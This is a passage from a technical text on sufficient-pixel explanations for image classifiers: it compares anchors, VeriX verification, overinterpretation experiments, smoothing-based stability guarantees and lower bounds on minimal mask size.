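Sampling can't establish that a decision always survives. If coin flips replace 100 features and only one of the $2^{100}$ completions changes the class, any feasible number of draws will almost certainly miss it. A prime implicant guarantees that no completion changes the class. Anchors, like δ-relevant sets, allow some completions to change it, but the anchors method samples from the neighbourhood of the input instead of the whole input space. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the two are otherwise nearly the same. The anchors method prefers conditions that many inputs meet. Under fair coin flips, a share $2^{-|S|}$ of all inputs matches the original input on the features in $S$, so the preferred anchor is the smallest set.

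Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, tested anchors with a more thorough search for failures. They computed anchors for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs, pasted each anchor onto other images from the same collection, and counted it as robust only if the prediction never changed.

| Backgrounds tried | Robust anchors, digits | Robust anchors, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
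| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

In one case, the classifier labeled a "keep right" sign on a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. These failures are consistent with the guarantee that anchors offer, because a mask with a survival probability of 0.999 has only a 37% chance of preserving the decision on all of 1,000 draws, and one with 0.95 has less than a 1% chance of doing so on all of 100. The table does show that little can be inferred about the worst case from a high average.

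The worst case may not be the right standard for images. Bassan and Katz's result makes Wäldchen and colleagues' objection about manipulated patches more precise, because the mask has to include at least one pixel of every patch that can change the prediction, and more if an attacker could still change it using the patch's remaining pixels. The mask therefore extends over the whole image even if the object occupies only a corner. How much of the image it covers depends on how few pixels the attacker needs. If any single pixel were enough, the mask would have to include them all.

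### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

A mask can also pass its test and still look meaningless. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly found the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least and replaced it with the average colour, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024. They then tested three kinds of network on the remaining pixels and trained new networks on those pixels alone.

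| Network | Full images | 5% chosen pixels | 5% random pixels | New network, chosen pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were on average slightly more confident about the remnants than about the full photographs. Four people shown 100 of the remnants classified 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for full images in earlier work. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the image borders. In a pizza image, the pixels lay along the plate and the table, and in a traffic light image, they were in the sky. A new network given only 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77%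 for the original network on full images.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that patterns without any meaning to people count as strong evidence for the classifier. But the explanation could also be at fault. The search selects pixels that keep the classifier confident when the other 95% of the image is flat colour. The original networks were not trained on such images, so their confidence on them may be an accident of their weights. A comparison of two ResNet18 networks, trained on the same photographs from different random starts, supports this suspicion. One classified the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while the other classified only 25.8% of the same remnants correctly.

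Carter and colleagues reply that the patterns must be real signals in the data, since new networks can learn from them and do well on test images. They also found that remnants chosen with one kind of network could train another. The previous section gives a reason to doubt this argument: the search chose each image's pixels to preserve the first network's prediction, so their positions may reveal that prediction, and a new network can learn to use them. Carter and colleagues labeled the images with the predicted class instead of the true one so that the true labels would not leak for misclassified images. The prediction can still leak, and it is correct for more than 92% of the images. The positions of random pixels cannot reveal the prediction, and networks trained on random pixels reach only about 50% accuracy. Some of the gap surely arises because the chosen pixels are more informative,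 but the experiment does not show how much.

The argument that the masks accurately reflect a faulty classifier is that the original networks were fixed before the search began, so they could not have learned a code, and they assign these remnants to the right class with high confidence. Carter and colleagues argue that a method which made the masks look more sensible would hide this from the user. They also found that misclassified images needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones, even though the networks' lower confidence on them should have made the sets larger. Training with randomly deleted pixels enlarged the sufficient sets and raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.5% to 91.0%. This suggests that small sets are associated with fragile classifiers, although such training also directly trains a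 network to handle missing pixels.

On both readings, the pixels are sufficient with one particular filler. That is a weaker condition than δ-relevance, since patterns that depend on a flat background might not preserve the decision under random fillings. Neither condition shows that the network relied on those pixels in the full photograph. In the pizza example, one could test this directly by photographing another dish on the same plate and table. If the network still predicts "pizza", the mask has revealed a real fault.

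### Adding features back

The sampling certificate applies when the features outside the mask are replaced. A user might also want to know whether restoring some of them to their original values would change the decision. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an explanation of a sea turtle photograph preserves the prediction, but adding three more patches of the same photograph changes the prediction to "coral reef".

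*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls a mask stable up to radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer features to it leaves the class unchanged. Features outside the mask are set to zero. For the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1), the mask {1} gives the input (1, 0, 0) and the output 1. Adding $x_3$ gives (1, 0, 1) and the output 0, so this mask isn't stable even at radius 1. The mask {1, 2} is stable at any radius.

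Checking every possible addition is infeasible for large inputs, so Xue and colleagues change the classifier. Their smoothed version deletes each feature at random, keeps it with probability λ, and averages the original classifier's scores over these deletions. An added feature can then affect the result only when it escapes deletion, so it changes each class score by at most λ. The lead of the top class over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, which gives a guaranteed radius of

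$$r=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{2\lambda}.$$

With scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, the radius is 1.4, so adding any one feature leaves the class unchanged. With the same scores and λ = 1/8, adding any two features would also leave it unchanged.

The lead cannot exceed 1, so λ must be at most 1/2 to guarantee anything, and at λ = 1/4 the radius is at most 2. In the experiments on photographs, a feature was one of 64 patches. A smaller λ allows a larger radius but gives the classifier less of the image, which lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not certify an explanation of the original one.

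Computing exact averages over independent deletions would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ features. Xue and colleagues instead make the deletions depend on each other so that only 64 patterns are possible, and one evaluation takes 64 runs. The bound still holds because it depends only on each feature's probability of surviving. When they searched for additions that changed the class, they often found none until they had added up to half of the image. The guaranteed radius is therefore probably much too cautious, although a failed search doesn't prove that no smaller addition would change the class.

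Jin and colleagues return to sampling and to the original classifier. They add a random set of at most $r$ features to the mask, repeat this several hundred times, and report how often the predicted class stays the same. In their image experiments, they divided each photograph into 196 patches and kept 49. With $r = 2$ there are 10,879 possible additions, and almost 99% of them add exactly two patches, so the reported rate mostly measures the effect of adding two. LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods on images, but the methods hardly differed on text.

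They also present a test for the stricter property that no addition changes the class. If 59 random additions all preserve the class, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. At radius 2 there are 10,879 possible additions, so more than 500 could still change the class, and the test doesn't certify the strict property in the usual sense. At that radius, one could try all of them instead.

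### Proofs for small networks

Neural network verifiers can establish the worst case without trying every input. A verifier receives a network and a range for each input feature, and either proves that the class is the same throughout the range or returns an input for which it differs. One method passes intervals through the layers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a small network whose input is (0, 1, 1). If the last two features stay fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score of the predicted class lies between 46 and 55, and that of the other class between 15 and 22. The ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed features guarantee the prediction.

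VeriX, a system by Wu and colleagues, uses a verifier both to find a mask and to check it. It starts with all pixels fixed and goes through them one at a time. For each pixel, the verifier checks whether the class can change when that pixel and all those already released vary by at most ε. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the mask, and the verifier's counterexample shows how changing it could alter the prediction.

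Because the guarantee covers every permitted change, one pass over the pixels leaves a set from which none can be dropped without losing the guarantee. The set still depends on the order in which pixels are released. For digits, starting with the pixels that affect the score least gave much smaller masks than a random order.

| | Digits, ε = 5% | Traffic signs, ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 of 784 pixels, 175 s | 357 of 1,024 pixels, 854 s |
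| VeriX, random order | 294 pixels, 157 s | 384 pixels, 814 s |
| Anchors | 495 pixels, 13 s | 558 pixels, 26 s |

VeriX's masks are smaller than the anchors, but they are verified only against tiny changes to the remaining pixels. For one image of a zero, the mask was empty at ε = 1% because no change that small could alter the prediction. A verified mask may therefore fail the sampling test, which replaces pixels entirely. The traffic-sign masks covered a third of the image even though each remaining pixel could change by only 0.5%, which fits the argument that worst-case masks become large.

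The networks are small too. The one for digits has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and an accuracy of 92.26%. With a larger convolutional network and ε = 3%, one explanation took 83 minutes for a digit and 3.6 hours for a traffic sign. A faster verifier can handle bigger networks but sometimes returns "unknown" for a pixel. VeriX keeps those pixels, so the mask is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. For the digits, it had 331 pixels instead of 181. With this verifier, a traffic sign network of 106,416 ReLU neurons took 8.5 seconds per pixel and 2.4 hours per image. At the same speed, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about five days, and verifying a network for such photographs would probably take longer per pixel.

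*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces this computation by shrinking the network. The method merges neurons that behave similarly and computes an output range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If a mask guarantees the prediction for the smaller network, it also does so for the original. A mask that fails on the smaller network may still work for the original, so the method restores some of the neurons and tries to drop more features. Bassan and colleagues report that the mask shrinks mostly while the network is still small, and that most of the masks they checked from heuristic methods were not sufficient.

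None of this shows how close a mask is to the smallest one. The hardness results rule out an efficient method that always finds a nearly smallest mask, but one can sometimes prove that a particular mask is nearly smallest. Bassan and Katz do this with contrastive examples. Every mask that guarantees the class must contain each feature that can change the class alone, and at least one feature from each pair that can change it only together. The number of such single features, plus the fewest features needed to include one from every pair, is a lower bound on the size of any mask. If the bound is 5, a mask with 7 features is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

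For the string 01000010, the single features are positions 4 and 5, and the only pair is positions 3 and 6. The bound is 2 + 1 = 3, so each of the two triples is provably a smallest mask. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs to check, but each check is comparatively quick because only two pixels vary.
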